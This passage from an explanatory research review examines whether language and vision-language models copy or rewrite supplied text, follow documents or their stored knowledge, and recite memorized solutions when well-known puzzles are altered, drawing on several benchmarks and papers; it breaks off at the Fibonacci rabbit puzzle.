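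A model that miscopies "prbolem" may have written a different non-word or restored "problem", so a higher error rate alone doesn't show restoration. The researchers therefore sorted the errors on altered words by what the model wrote. For scrambled English words, the share of errors in which the model wrote the original word ranged from 0% for Gemini-3-Flash to 58.63% for olmOCR-2-7B.

These figures are shares of the errors. The paper's text describes them as shares of all altered words, but the categories add up to 100% without including words that the model copied correctly. olmOCR-2-7B misread 4.81% of scrambled words and restored the original in 58.63% of those cases, so it restored about 2.8% of all scrambled words. The fourth column below gives the same calculation for other systems, and the last column shows errors on unaltered words.

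| System | Scrambled words misread | Share of those errors that restored the original | Scrambled words restored (approx.) | Errors on unaltered words, clean page → scrambled page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract (traditional) | 0.69% | 0% | 0% | 0.40% → 0.57% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.60% | 0% | 0% | 0.35% → 0.41% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.37% | 23.99% | 0.8% | 0.73% → 2.45% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.00% | 27.35% | 0.8% | 0.35% → 2.18% |
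| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3.95% | 31.33% | 1.2% | 0.40% → 2.93% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.40% | 46.37% | 4.8% | 1.34% → 7.89% |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B (specialized) | 1.96% | 53.69% | 1.1% | 0.36% → 1.66% |
| olmOCR-2-7B (specialized) | 4.81% | 58.63% | 2.8% | 0.42% → 3.76% |

By this measure, InternVL3.5-4B restored more words than olmOCR-2-7B, but every system in the table copied about 90% or more of the scrambled words exactly.

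Scrambling about 7% of the words on a page made Qwen3-VL-4B about seven times as likely to get the other words wrong, and olmOCR-2-7B about nine times. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* suggests that restoring scrambled words and making errors elsewhere share a mechanism, because models prone to one tend to be prone to the other. The increase could also come from models losing their place near a scrambled word and skipping a line, since every missed word counts as an error. The published error rates don't separate these two explanations.

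The paper also concludes that in all three languages, traditional programs are affected least and general-purpose models most. Its English figures mostly support this, but its Chinese and Korean figures support it less clearly. On Chinese pages, the least affected system was Qwen3-VL-4B, a general-purpose model whose error rate fell slightly. On Korean pages with random replacements, Tesseract, a traditional program, deteriorated more than any other system.

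### One word at a time

In a follow-up, the researchers highlighted one word on each English page and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. The model restored 4.9% of scrambled words, 6.0% of words with visual substitutions and none of the randomly replaced ones. It restored 10% of scrambled six-letter words, 3.2% of seven-letter words and none with eight or more letters, although each group contained fewer than 90 words.

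FaithC4 is mainly a test of the language prior, and its results shouldn't count as evidence that models recite memorized passages. Nobody checked whether Qwen3-VL-4B had memorized any of these web pages. If it had, it could have recovered an original word from the surrounding sentence, whatever replaced it. But it never restored a randomly replaced word. It restored words only when their altered form still resembled the original, as one would expect from a model that knows how English words look.

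The researchers also compared the model's internal activity for the altered and original versions of each word. Of the 20 scrambled words the model restored, 19 came from the quarter of cases where last-layer activity differed least. This is less informative than it sounds, because the last layer's activity feeds directly into the choice of the next word. If the model is about to write "problem" in both cases, its activity there should be similar.

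### Instructions, thinking and size

FaithC4's standard instruction is to output the text, with no guidance on mistakes, so a model might reasonably correct typing errors. When the researchers told two Qwen models to transcribe exactly and correct nothing, the extra errors on altered pages fell by roughly 30–50%. For Qwen3-VL-4B on scrambled pages, the increase in word error rate shrank from 2.04 to 1.07 points, but the same instruction raised its error rate on clean pages from 0.29% to 0.66%. Part of the default behavior therefore depends on how the model interprets the request, but much of it remains even when the model is explicitly told not to correct anything.

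Turning on thinking mode made almost no difference. Neither model wrote any intermediate steps, so this is a weak test of whether reasoning would help.

Model size also had no steady effect. In both Qwen families, the 2-billion-parameter model was less sensitive to altered text than the 4-billion-parameter model, and larger models were no worse than the 4-billion-parameter model. This pattern looks different from both the earlier decline on Memo Trap and a clean recovery.

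Models can also misread altered pages where there is no familiar word to restore. Qwen3-VL-4B had to extract ten-character product codes, which are random strings, from 150 real business documents. It scored 35% on F1, which penalizes both missed and wrong codes. A two-step system that transcribed the page with the specialized model MinerU2.5-Pro and passed the text to a language model scored 99%. Some apparent rewriting on other pages may come from difficulty reading unfamiliar strings.

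### Ancient Greek, with and without the image

In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) tried to separate difficulty in reading from the influence of familiar language. They compared five vision-language models with the traditional OCR programs Tesseract and Kraken on Ancient Greek and, in the current version of the study, Arabic. On real scans, the two kinds of system overlapped in accuracy. Kraken and the vision-language model LightOnOCR-1B both had a median character error rate of 4.1% on the Greek pages, while Tesseract was worse than most of the models.

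They then rendered pages of altered text, shuffling whole words in some and letters in others. Shuffling letters at the strongest setting raised the median error rate on Greek by 12.6 to 42.5 percentage points for the vision-language models, compared with 2.8 to 6.1 points for the traditional programs. The gap was similar for Arabic.

Shuffling words had little effect; the largest median increase on Greek was 0.62 points. A model reciting a memorized passage would tend to restore the usual word order, producing many errors, so this result gives little sign of recitation. The letter result is harder to interpret because, as Karamolegkou and colleagues acknowledge, it could come from models repairing words or from greater trouble with unfamiliar letter sequences.

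To look further, they measured how much each piece of a transcription depended on the image. They took the model's own transcription of a real scan and ran it through the model twice, with and without the picture, recording the probability of each token it had written. The difference is the image gain:

$$\text{gain}(t) = \log p(t \mid \text{image, prompt}) - \log p(t \mid \text{prompt})$$

Both probabilities also depend on the text transcribed so far. A gain near zero means the token would have been about as likely without the page image. If the logarithm is natural, a gain of 0.17 means the image made the token about 1.2 times as likely, and a gain of 1.97 means about 7 times.

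When olmOCR-2-7B replaced a Greek word with a different one, its median gain was 0.17, compared with 1.40 for small slips such as a wrong accent. Qwen3-VL-8B had a median gain of 1.97 on replaced words and 1.30 on small slips. Comparing errors on the same page shrank olmOCR-2-7B's difference between replaced words and small slips to −0.31 and left Qwen3-VL-8B's at +0.68. Both differences were statistically significant, in opposite directions. A third model, Qwen3-VL-2B, showed no clear difference.

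Two models can make the same sort of mistake for different reasons. When olmOCR wrote a word that wasn't on the page, the preceding text often made that word likely. When Qwen3-VL-8B did so, it was still relying on the picture and apparently misread it. The transcriptions alone couldn't have shown this difference. The difference also didn't carry over to Arabic, where replaced words had a lower median gain than small slips in all three models. A low gain doesn't show whether a model memorized the passage or used general knowledge of Greek, since either would make the next word likely without a picture.

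The researchers also tried to use the contrast as a remedy, with a method called M3ID that lowers the score of words the model would favor without the image. For the two Qwen models, it cut the median character error rate on Greek by 1.06 and 1.73 points but raised it on Arabic by 7.76 and 2.91 points. Lowering these scores is apparently not a reliable fix, because the predictions a model makes without the image also help it read.

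### Real misspellings in a Uruguayan archive

Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, studied typists' real errors rather than artificial ones like those in FaithC4 and the rendered Greek pages. They tested 17 systems on 175 microfilm images from an archive of documents mainly from Uruguay's 1973–1985 military dictatorship. They prompted the models that accept instructions to preserve the original spelling, mark unreadable passages, and not invent missing text.

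Vision-language models did best by the usual measure. Qwen 3.6 with reasoning mode on had a median character error rate (CER) of 1.72%, compared with 5.74% for docTR, the best traditional program. But Qwen's mean CER was 11.17% because it failed badly on some pages, for example by leaving out large parts of the text.

The models corrected spelling inconsistently. Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode corrected the misspelling "avejas" but kept "permamentes", a misspelling of "permanentes". docTR seemed to attempt no corrections, though it misread some words. Surya kept more Spanish misspellings but tended to turn unclear words into English ones. This inconsistency is evidence against the idea that a model either copies or edits consistently throughout a document.

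In more serious cases, models swapped one personal name or country for another and added people to lists of names, even though the text was clearly legible. These are grave errors in an archive that people use to investigate human rights abuses, but they barely affect the character error rate. Replacing "José" with "Juan" on a page of 2,000 characters changes three characters and adds 0.15 percentage points to the rate.

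Gardella and colleagues present these cases as examples. They didn't count how often such cases occur or test whether any model had memorized the documents. On one patch with no readable text, different models wrote different plausible words, which looks like guessing from a language prior. Models that were all recalling the same memorized document would probably agree more.

### What a copying test can isolate

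Copying tests give the model the correct output in the prompt. The model doesn't have to know a fact or work anything out, so a wrong answer is hard to blame on a difficult question. If a model told to copy exactly writes "gold" where the prompt has "glib", something other than the supplied word controlled that part of its output. The evidence for this is clear with text prompts and slightly less clear with images, where the model may have failed to make out the letters. The test doesn't show whether correcting a suspected slip would have been the better inference.

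A test that uses only typing errors can't show that the competing word came from a memorized passage. The altered quotations in Resisting Correction come close, but researchers would need to score them separately from the misspellings, check that the model has memorized the original quotations, and include an unfamiliar sentence for comparison.

We learn much less from a model's success on these tests than from its failure, because success requires only copying. The smallest PaLM model beat the largest on Resisting Correction with the original prompt. Tesseract, a program that turns shapes into letters, restored none of FaithC4's scrambled words and was among the most faithful systems on the English pages.

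## Tests that ask questions about a document that contradicts the model's knowledge

To answer a question about a document, a model has to find the relevant statement and use it, which is more than a copying test requires. In the standard test, the researcher asks a question without a document, records the model's answer, then asks again with a document that gives a different answer. Many of these documents are false, and a user might want the model to reject them, but the tests here only record whether the model used the document or its memory.

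Most of these tests concern stored facts rather than memorized passages, so prefix extraction is of little use for checking the model's memory. Researchers instead ask the model the same question without the document.

### Entity substitution

Much of the later work builds on a method called entity substitution. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) took questions whose answer was a name, date or number and replaced every occurrence of that answer in the accompanying passage with another of the same type. In one example, the passage said that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917. After "Germany" was changed to "Taiwan", the model still answered "Germany" when asked whom the US fought in the First World War.

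They mainly tested T5, a Google language model, after training it further to answer questions from a retrieved passage. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly from the original passage, and sorted its answers to the altered passage into original, substitute and other. Their main measure is the memorization ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of original answers and $p_s$ the share of substitute answers. Suppose a model sees 100 altered passages and gives the original answer 20 times, the substitute 50 times and something else 30 times. Its memorization ratio is 20/70, or about 0.29. A model that gives 4 original answers, 10 substitutes and 86 other answers has the same ratio, although it rarely gives either the original or the substitute. Interpreting the ratio therefore requires the share of other answers, which Longpre and colleagues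 also report.

A T5 model trained on Natural Questions, a standard question-answering dataset, rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time. It gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, depending on the test set. A model trained on questions about news articles gave the original up to 75% of the time. The ratio of original to substitute answers was highest for questions the model had seen in training or similar ones, and it rose with model size from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. In 62–76% of the cases where the model trained on Natural Questions gave the original answer, it was less confident than it had been with the unaltered passage, so the substitution often had some effect even when the model appeared to ignore it.

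Some of the failures may come from flawed passages. When the researchers checked a sample, they found the expected answer in 82% of the altered passages and 91% of the originals. Passing their filter is also weak evidence that a model remembers the answer, because a model that answers correctly from the original passage may have read the answer there. This matters most when the ratio is low. Du and colleagues note that the questions with the lowest ratios include some whose original answer the model may never have known. Similarly, Fouilhé and colleagues found that GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models almost never gave a book's actual author when the prompt named a different one, but these models couldn't name any of the authors without that prompt either.

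Longpre and colleagues also found that adding altered passages to the training data reduced recitation to negligible levels. The T5 models could evidently answer from the passage, but their original training had not taught them to do so consistently.

### Fluent counter-evidence

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suspected that models could easily detect faults in documents made by substitution. So in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, they had ChatGPT write a new passage for each false answer instead of editing an old one.

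The researchers first asked each of eight models a question and had it write out the background to its answer. For example, a model might answer that Demis Hassabis is chief scientist at Google DeepMind. They then chose another answer, such as Jeff Dean, and had ChatGPT make up a passage to support it. As a memory check, they gave the model its own background text as a document and discarded the question if its answer changed, which happened between 0.7% and 16.6% of the time. In the final test, the model chose between its remembered answer, the new one and "uncertain".

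The models mostly followed the invented passage when it was the only document, but they mostly kept their remembered answers when tested with entity substitution on questions from the same dataset. Xie and colleagues used the same models in both tests, so the documents must account for much of the difference from the 2021 results.

One of their substituted passages shows a likely reason. It calls London the capital of the USA and says the city has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C.", which counts as relying on memory, but the monument also points to Washington, and a careful reader might conclude that naming London was a mistake. Substitution often leaves such clues, so an answer that a researcher scores as recall may be partly an inference from the context.

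In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) writes that models ignored the document about 47% of the time in Longpre's study and followed it about 96% of the time in Xie's. He calls this a 49-point gap, but he is subtracting a rate of ignoring the document from a rate of following it. The 47% also averages over large differences, since Longpre and colleagues found that the share of original answers depends heavily on the training data.

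The two kinds of document differ in fluency, but the invented passages also repeat the false answer and offer evidence for it. One says that Néma is the capital of France and cites an official government website. Fouilhé and colleagues tested some of these features separately, with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". When the prompt stated the false capital twice instead of once, every Pythia model chose it 85–97% of the time. Replacing the single sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens increased context-following in all 31 models they tested, by a median of 19 percentage points.

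In the same study, inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised context-following from 29% to 93% in one Pythia model, but lowered it by as much as 39 points in models from other families. A longer document can therefore change the result even when the extra text is irrelevant, so comparisons of short edited passages with long invented ones need to control for length.

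Other documents in the prompt also affect which answer a model gives. When Xie and colleagues supplied one passage that supported the model's memory and one that contradicted it, the models tended to keep their remembered answers. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports something similar for models that read many passages at once. When the researchers altered every passage, the memorization ratio was only 2–15%, but when they altered only some, the models favored the original answer. Augenstein adds that models reject documents with artificial conflicts more often than documents that a real search retrieves.

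### Changing what the task requires

Most of these studies ask the model to answer from the document. *Task Matters* keeps the conflict the same and varies the task. It uses questions with more than one acceptable answer and identifies which answer a model favors by asking each one in several ways. Each question then comes with one of three kinds of passage. If a model's favored answer is that boulders caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, one passage supports that answer. Another gives a plausible alternative, such as the pull of Mars's gravity, and the last attributes the grooves to an alien dance party.

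The easiest task is to copy the sentence that answers the question. Other tasks require the model to answer from the passage alone, to ignore the passage and answer from stored knowledge, or to report both views. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and five open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

Contradictions barely affected the models' ability to copy the right sentence from the passage. When they had to answer from the passage alone, all six models did worse if it contradicted what they knew, and GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower with the implausible passage than with the one that matched its knowledge. The pattern held even among questions where the model had copied the right sentence. Copying is therefore a useful comprehension check, because it shows that a model can locate the statement and still fail to answer from it.

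GPT-5.2 also made errors when given the opposite instruction, to rely on stored knowledge. It scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% when the passage gave a plausible alternative and 71.8% when the alternative was absurd. A general preference for the passage would explain these errors, but not the model's tendency to rely on memory when told to use the passage.

The plausible passages came from the original datasets, which count the answers in those passages as acceptable. GPT-5.2 may therefore have been less confident in its own answer than it would be about a national capital. An answer that follows such a passage violates the instruction but isn't necessarily factually wrong.

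*Task Matters* also found a problem with scoring. Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether a free-text answer is correct, and the judge also has stored knowledge. On 50 examples, agreement between GPT-4o and human graders was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, compared with 0.90 among the humans. Kappa corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1. In one case, a passage said that people can treat toothache at home and recommended motor oil. The reference answer was "Yes", but GPT-4o marked a response based on the passage as incorrect because the advice was dangerous. Grading errors like this would make a model look less faithful to the document than it was.

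### Changing how the question is asked

Jeripity Venkata tested models on 450 factual questions, such as who directed a film, each paired with a one-sentence "document" that gave a wrong answer. In one condition, the model saw the document and the question together. In another, it first answered the question unaided, then saw the document with a note that a new source disagreed. In a separate experiment on 100 questions, Jeripity Venkata instructed the model either to use only the document or to use its own knowledge. The table shows how often, in percent, each model gave the document's answer, and how accurate it was without a document.

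| Model | Correct with no document | Document alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 100 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2 | 97.6 | 96.0 | 100 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1 | 84.7 | 72.5 | 100 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 100 | 70.8 |

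The models often didn't know the right answer, so some of the high figures in the third column involve no real conflict. But four of the five models also followed the document at least 94% of the time on the one-third of questions whose subjects had the most Wikipedia views. The document was a single sentence, so it apparently doesn't take a fluent, detailed argument to override these models' memories. A plain false statement also contains no clue, like the Washington Monument, that contradicts it.

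Memory had more influence once a model had given its answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then switched to the document's answer on 95.3% of questions about obscure subjects and 71.7% of those about popular ones. DeepSeek V3's figure in that column is low partly because about a quarter of its responses gave neither answer.

The largest differences came from the instructions, but the prompt that told the model to use its own knowledge also warned that the document might contain errors. GPT-5.5 resisted the document about 94% of the time under this prompt, whereas GPT-5.2 in *Task Matters* got only 33.7% right with a plausible conflicting passage. The warning may explain part of this gap, but the studies also used different models, and *Task Matters* used longer passages and more debatable questions.

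Jeripity Venkata argues that the literature's contradictions disappear once researchers separate three situations: a document on its own, a document that competes with an answer already present, and a task that names the source to use. His results support the claim that these situations differ, but they do not settle the disagreement between Longpre and Xie. He places both studies in the first situation and attributes the difference to the quality of the documents, which he did not vary. The comparison that Xie and colleagues made with the same models is better evidence on that point.

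Much smaller changes of wording can have a similar effect. Fouilhé and colleagues put a false statement about a country's capital before five versions of the question, none of which named a source. With the question-and-answer format, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B never favored the capital it had memorized. When the prompt ended with a phrase like "Of course, the capital of Poland is", it favored the memorized capital 95% of the time. Without "Of course", it did so 71% of the time. Perhaps "of course" suggests that common knowledge should follow, but the researchers say they don't know which features of the language are responsible.

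All 31 models were open-weight, and the researchers gave them plain text to continue instead of a chat conversation, so the exact figures may not apply to chatbots. Still, for the same model and the same facts, the memorization ratio could have been close to zero or close to one depending on which wording was used, which makes it hard to describe a model as generally following its context or generally answering from memory.

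### Scrambling the document

Another way to test whether a model needs a document is to damage the document. If the answer depends on the document, accuracy should fall as the damage increases. A model that still answers correctly after the evidence is gone must be getting the answer from somewhere else. *Enhancing LLM Evaluations* (Bradley, 2025) gives each character of the document a probability $p$ of being replaced with a random one and leaves the question and answer options intact. The curve of the model's score $s(p)$ runs from the ordinary test score at $p = 0$ to the score on meaningless text at $p = 1$.

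At a garbling rate of 0.2, a five-letter word has about a 33% chance of staying intact ($0.8^5$). At 0.4, the chance is about 8%. A model can often still guess a garbled word from the remaining letters.

In an early version of the test with three options per question, the best model scored about 65% on completely garbled text, where guessing would give 33%. It must have used the questions and options to get the extra correct answers, but that doesn't mean it had memorized the documents. The question may ask for a widely known fact, or the options may reveal the answer. Bradley gives the example of a question with the options "3", "5" and "10/2". Since the last two are equal and only one option can be right, the answer is probably "3" whatever the question is.

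To remove questions that can be answered without the documents, Bradley gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro 10,000 questions with no documents and kept the 1,027 that both got wrong. He calls this set the contextual core. Asking a model whether it had enough information to answer didn't work as a filter, because it still did better than chance on questions where it had answered no.

He then tested 12 models on the core. Their scores were high and similar with clean documents, but spread out at rates of 0.3 to 0.4. By 0.6, every model except OpenAI's o1-preview and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had fallen well below the 33% expected from guessing. This is partly because the core was selected to contain questions that mislead models without the document, so a model that can no longer read the text tends to choose the same wrong options. The effect was strongest in the models used to select the questions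 and in a closely related model.

Bradley presents a high score on garbled text as a sign of reasoning, and working out an answer from fragments may well involve some. But a model can also raise its score by restoring damaged words from general knowledge of the language, the same tendency that made some models unfaithful when they transcribed scrambled words in FaithC4. The curve doesn't separate the two abilities, so a good score at a rate of 0.4 could come from either.

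### Removing an example that a puzzle depends on

*Load-Bearing Context* deletes one specific piece of the document, whereas garbling damages the whole document at random. It uses 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, each with a set of sentences in an unfamiliar language and their English translations. The solver has to work out the rules and translate new sentences. The puzzles are designed to need no outside knowledge, so the only stored knowledge a solver should use is an ordinary command of English.

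The researchers look for words that occur in only one example. In a puzzle about Pali, only the third example contains *hoti*, which means "is", and two of the questions need that word. The Question Damage Score of an example $j$ counts such questions:

$$D_Q(j) = \text{number of questions that need a word found only in example } j$$

The third Pali example therefore scores 2. In 7 puzzles, every example scored zero, meaning the examples overlap enough that a solver could lose any one of them and still answer the questions. The other 46 puzzles each had at least one example whose removal should make a question unanswerable. The researchers made two versions of each puzzle, one without the highest-scoring example and one without a random example. They told Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 to use only the supplied text and to write "N/A" if it was insufficient.

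The models rarely abstained. Among the 106 altered puzzles, GPT-5.4 never abstained on one it had answered in its original form, and Gemini did so twice. Claude did so 21 times, but almost equally often after random deletions (10) and targeted ones (11), so the loss of necessary evidence does not explain its abstentions.

After targeted deletions, the share of exactly correct answers across the puzzles Gemini attempted fell only slightly, from 74.7% to 70.4%. A small fall is expected because each deletion affects only some of a puzzle's questions. The researchers therefore looked for individual puzzles that Gemini, given the answer key, had labeled no longer solvable after the deletion. On 21 of these, Gemini's score as a solver stayed the same or improved. On a Cherokee puzzle, it rose from 70% to 90% after the researchers removed an example that Gemini had labeled critical.

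If a model gives the same answer after the evidence for it is removed, that is suspicious, because a solver who relied on the evidence should no longer be able to find the answer. The puzzles and solutions are public, so Gemini may have memorized some of them, or it may have relied on a language prior. A model might also work out the missing word from what remains of the puzzle. The score treats each string between spaces as one unit, but a word that occurs only once may combine a stem and an ending that both appear elsewhere. Gemini judged 33 of the 46 supposedly broken puzzles to be unsolvable, while GPT-5.4 judged only 23 to be. The study does not distinguish between memorization, reliance on a language prior, and inference from the rest of the puzzle.

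A simpler possible explanation is that Gemini had already failed the affected questions in the original version. The deletion would then not have lowered its score, which also covers the questions the deletion did not affect. Each model also attempted each version only once, and Gemini's score on a puzzle fell by as much as 40 points after deletions that removed nothing necessary. A rise of 20 points on the Cherokee puzzle is therefore weak evidence of anything. More convincing evidence would be a model that repeatedly produces *hoti*, or another word it couldn't have inferred, after the only example containing it is deleted.

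### Stories with changed names

A puzzle can be designed to exclude stored knowledge, but following a story requires some, such as what a prosecutor does or why someone might lie to a friend. In *Beyond Math*, Jiang and Ferraro (2026) therefore try to limit what a model draws from memory without eliminating it. Their tasks include guessing which character in a television series speaks a line, answering questions about dialogue from *Friends*, and judging a character's personality. A model that has memorized the script can name the speaker without understanding the scene.

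Jiang and Ferraro replaced characters' names, for example changing Sheldon and Amy to Jie Zhang and Xiaoling Wang. They first checked how this affected recall, using 200 excerpts from series, films and novels. With the original names, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 identified the source of 94–98% of the excerpts. With names from another culture, they still identified 24–40%.

Accuracy at guessing the speaker then fell from 78.2% to 32.0% for GPT-4o and by about 30 points for the other two models. Scores on most other tasks fell less. GPT-4o lost 5.7 points on the questions about *Friends* and 4 on personality. Three graduate students who tried the altered items scored within 2.2 points of their results on the originals, which suggests that the scenes still contained enough information for a person to answer.

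This is good evidence that the models relied on familiar names, but weaker evidence for Jiang and Ferraro's interpretation that they were reciting scripts. A model may know from many descriptions of Sheldon that he is pedantic, and recognize a pedantic line as his without having memorized it. Changing the name also keeps the model from using that knowledge, even though models are meant to use such background in the study.

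Jiang and Ferraro also tested prompts that encouraged or discouraged recall. Telling the models to retrieve names directly from memory left their accuracy at guessing speakers almost unchanged, which Jiang and Ferraro take as a sign that the models were already doing so, though the models could also have ignored the instruction. Telling them to consider relationships, events and personality instead lowered accuracy by about 10%. Jiang and Ferraro say that this second kind of prompt partly restored performance after the names had changed, but they report lower scores with the prompt in 15 of 18 combinations of model and task, and higher scores in 2.

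### When the document contains the answer

Questions about a document that contradicts the model's knowledge are a good test of whether the model relied on the document or its memory, but a much weaker test of whether it inferred anything, because the document usually states the answer outright.

Besides T5, Longpre and colleagues trained a version of RoBERTa that answers by selecting a stretch of the passage. Once "Germany" is no longer in the passage, this model can't output it. The model will look very faithful to the context on the memorization ratio because it can only copy.

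A model that can answer freely may do little more than copy from the context. Fouilhé and colleagues changed their false statements from "The capital of Poland is London" to "The capital of Poland is not London". The change made little difference to how often Pythia-160M, one of the smallest models, chose the city in the sentence, but it reduced the rate for Pythia-12B by 42 percentage points. If a model answers "London" to both sentences, its first answer counts as context-following, but its second shows that it did not reach the first by understanding the sentence.

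In *Untangle the KNOT*, Liu, Yao and colleagues similarly argue that earlier work measured whether models could extract conflicting facts but neglected whether they could reason with them. A harder question about the altered war passage might be which continent America's enemy was on. To answer "Asia," the model would have to combine "Taiwan" from the passage with its stored knowledge of geography, while "Europe" would suggest that it was still relying on its memory of Germany. Even this question requires only one familiar step beyond the text.

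## Altered riddles and puzzles, given to models and people

When a document states the answer, a model can succeed by copying it. Altered puzzles largely rule this out because the prompt usually doesn't state the answer. A researcher changes one condition of a well-known puzzle so that the remembered solution no longer works, and the model has to find a new one. The new answer is often much easier to reach than the old one, so difficulty is an unlikely reason for failure.

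*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses a puzzle about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colors meet, both turn the third color. The task is to determine whether they can all end up the same color. Each meeting removes one chameleon from each of two colors and adds two to the third, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by three. For every chameleon to become maroon, the purple and yellow counts must both reach zero, which is possible only if they differ by a multiple of three at the start. The same reasoning applies to the other colors. The starting counts differ by 2, 2 and 4, so the chameleons can't all end up the same color.

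The altered version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon. OpenAI's o1 answered yes, but it used the old argument about remainders. It showed that remainders no longer ruled out a single color and concluded that one was possible, without describing any sequence of meetings. Scoring only the final answer would not detect this.

Malek and colleagues made 97 famous puzzles trivial in this way and had people read the models' solutions. They found wrong or unnecessary material from the original puzzle in 38 of o1's 97 solutions and 80 of Gemini 1.5 Pro's. Twenty-two of o1's solutions were nearly identical to the original puzzle's solution and gave a wrong answer. Such a close match is better evidence of recitation than a wrong answer alone, because an ordinary mistake would be unlikely to reproduce a whole published argument.

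All ten models scored on both the original and the trivial versions were less accurate on the trivial ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro dropped from 79% to 18%, while o3 dropped only from 88% to 74%.

To test whether familiar wording was responsible, the researchers had o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite 64 of the trivial puzzles in new settings, then checked the rewrites. In one, the chameleons became supporters of three football clubs, and when two rivals meet, both switch to the third club. All nine models in this comparison did better on the rewritten versions, by 5 to 19 percentage points. On these 64 puzzles, GPT-4o scored 58% on the originals, 33% on the trivial versions and 52% on the rewrites, so changing the wording reversed most of its loss. o1 scored 77%, 50% and 59%, so most of its loss remained.

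### Changing one word in a school problem

*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoR-Bench, a Chinese-language benchmark with 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs of image problems. Most of the problems are at elementary-school level. In one, a boat that travels at 15 km/h in still water takes 8 hours to sail downstream from A to B with a 3 km/h current, and the solver must find how long the return trip takes. The distance is 8 × (15 + 3) = 144 km and the boat returns at 15 − 3 = 12 km/h, so the return trip takes 12 hours.

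In the altered version, the boat drifts from A to B, so it covers only 8 × 3 = 24 km and the return takes 2 hours. Given an English translation, o1 still answered 12. It also failed when the problem described the boat as "floating", but it noticed the change when the problem used both words. The model could evidently solve the altered problem when the wording emphasized the change enough.

On the text problems, o1 fell from 86% to 30% and DeepSeek-R1 from 86% to 23%. The average loss across all models was 52 points. Many of the image problems use famous optical illusions, altered so that the usual explanation is wrong. GPT-4.5 fell from 91% to 18% on these, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 63% to 38%. Yan and colleagues read the responses and found that OpenAI's models named the famous illusion much more often than Claude did. Recognizing the illusion seems to have raised scores on the originals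 and lowered them on the altered versions.

These losses are partly due to how the researchers chose the problems. They picked originals that leading models already solved well but didn't filter the altered versions this way, so some decline was likely in any case. They also didn't check whether each model had memorized each problem, and they didn't give the problems to people.

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) made 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles and tested 11 models. They describe accuracy on the originals as near-perfect. On the variants, o3 scored 60%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58%, Claude Sonnet 4 54% and GPT-4o 30%. Five small open-weight models scored between 22% and 50%.

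One altered puzzle puts three ants on the corners of a triangle. In the original, each ant picks a direction at random, and the chance of a collision is 3/4, because only two of the eight combinations avoid one. In the variant, the ants all "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they never collide. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4. One model wrote that it was reading the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". That reading is reasonable, because a direction that is already fixed can't be picked at random, so the sentence looks like an editing mistake. Giving the original answer to an altered puzzle is good evidence of recitation only if a careful reader would take the change as intended.

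### Prompts that warn of a change

If models treat alterations as typing errors, telling them that the text is correct should help. Yan and colleagues added a notice that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and that the model should follow their literal meaning. On the altered text problems, the notice raised the average score by about 5 points and o1's score by 11 points, to 41%.

But the notice lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 82% to 44%, partly because the model became too literal. When asked whether a coin game was fair, it replied that it couldn't answer because the problem didn't define "fair".

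Showing nine leading models the original problem and its solution before the altered one also raised their accuracy, by 5 points on average, and combining this with the notice raised it by 13. Showing them five other altered problems with solutions raised it by 10. None of these changes brought the models close to their scores on the originals.

The hardest altered problems were those with no solution, such as finding an odd ball with an inaccurate balance. Without help, none of the nine models recognized more than 14% of these as unsolvable. With the notice and one unsolvable example, GPT-4.5 reached 58%, but DeepSeek-R1 reached only 11%. Yan and colleagues also had to firmly instruct the language model that graded the answers not to question the reference answer, because otherwise it objected to the problem instead of grading the response.

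Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used a longer prompt that told models to read the puzzle twice, avoid memorized solutions, and not assume a standard interpretation. The five open-weight models gained 5 to 10 points. Warnings therefore help, as the instruction to copy exactly did in the transcription tests, but they recover only part of the loss.

### The infertile rabbits

Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle starts with one newborn pair. Each pair produces a new pair every month from its second month on, and no rabbit dies. The number of pairs in month $n$ is then the sum of the two previous months:

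$$F_n = F_{n-1} + F_{n-2}$$

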